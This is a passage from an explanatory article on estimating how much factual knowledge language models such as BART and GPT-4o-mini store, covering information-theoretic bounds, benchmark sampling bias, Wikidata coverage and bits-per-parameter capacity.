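where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). The first term is the uncertainty about whether the model is right. The second is the uncertainty about which other answer is correct when it is wrong. The model's answer must therefore supply at least

log₂ M − H(e) − e log₂(M − 1) bits per question.

As an illustration, take 1,024 equally likely answers, so that log₂ M = 10:

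- At 25% accuracy, e = 0.75, and the minimum is 10 − 0.811 − 7.499 = 1.69 bits.
- At 0.75% accuracy, e = 0.9925, and the minimum is 10 − 0.0637 − 9.9236 ≈ 0.013 bits.

These accuracies are close to BART-large's scores on Natural Questions with and without pretraining. But the real questions do not have 1,024 equally likely answers, so the results do not measure BART. As on LAMA, a model can raise its score by always giving a common answer, without any knowledge of the subjects.

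The 1.69 bits are also a minimum. A model that stored a quarter of the answers perfectly and nothing about the others would hold an average of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 bits per question.

### From a sample to all facts

Multiplying a benchmark score, or the bits per question, by the number of facts in the world gives a valid estimate of a model's total factual knowledge only if the questions are a random sample of those facts. Suppose there are a billion facts, of which 10 million are well known, and a model can recall 60% of the well-known facts and 2% of the others. It can then recall 6 million plus 19.8 million, or about 26 million. A benchmark made up of well-known facts would give it a score of 60%, and multiplying that by a billion would give 600 million, about 23 times too many.

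Each tier of Li's test has the same number of questions, but the world contains far more obscure facts than common ones, so a model's average over the tiers is not its expected score on a randomly chosen fact. Weighting the questions differently would solve this only if the researchers knew how many facts of each kind exist.

There is also no complete list of facts to sample from. About 37% of Wikidata's entries are scholarly articles, so a random sample would contain many questions about publication details. Wikidata also lacks much of what models can state. Hu and colleagues could not find 36.8% of a sample of GPTKB 2.0 entities in Wikidata, though about nine in ten of the missing entities turned out to be real.

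### Comparing the count with storage capacity

One can compare the number of triples with a model's capacity by assuming a size for each triple. Li estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits, since it is one of roughly 500 plausible years, while a Wikidata triple may take about 27 bits. If the average triple takes 20 bits, the 101 million triples from GPT-4o-mini contain about 2 billion bits.

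OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini, but Hu and colleagues cite press estimates of about 8 billion parameters. At the measured ceilings of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter, a model that size could hold 16 or 29 billion bits. The triples would fill about 13% or 7% of that capacity, and the 31% of triples that the web check confirmed would fill 4% or 2%.

Hu and colleagues express the same comparison as 79 parameters per triple, whereas the experiments with invented biographies imply that 4 could be enough. A model also has to store language skills, and ordinary training is less favourable to storing facts than those experiments, so the difference does not mean that the other parameters are empty or full of facts that the crawl missed.
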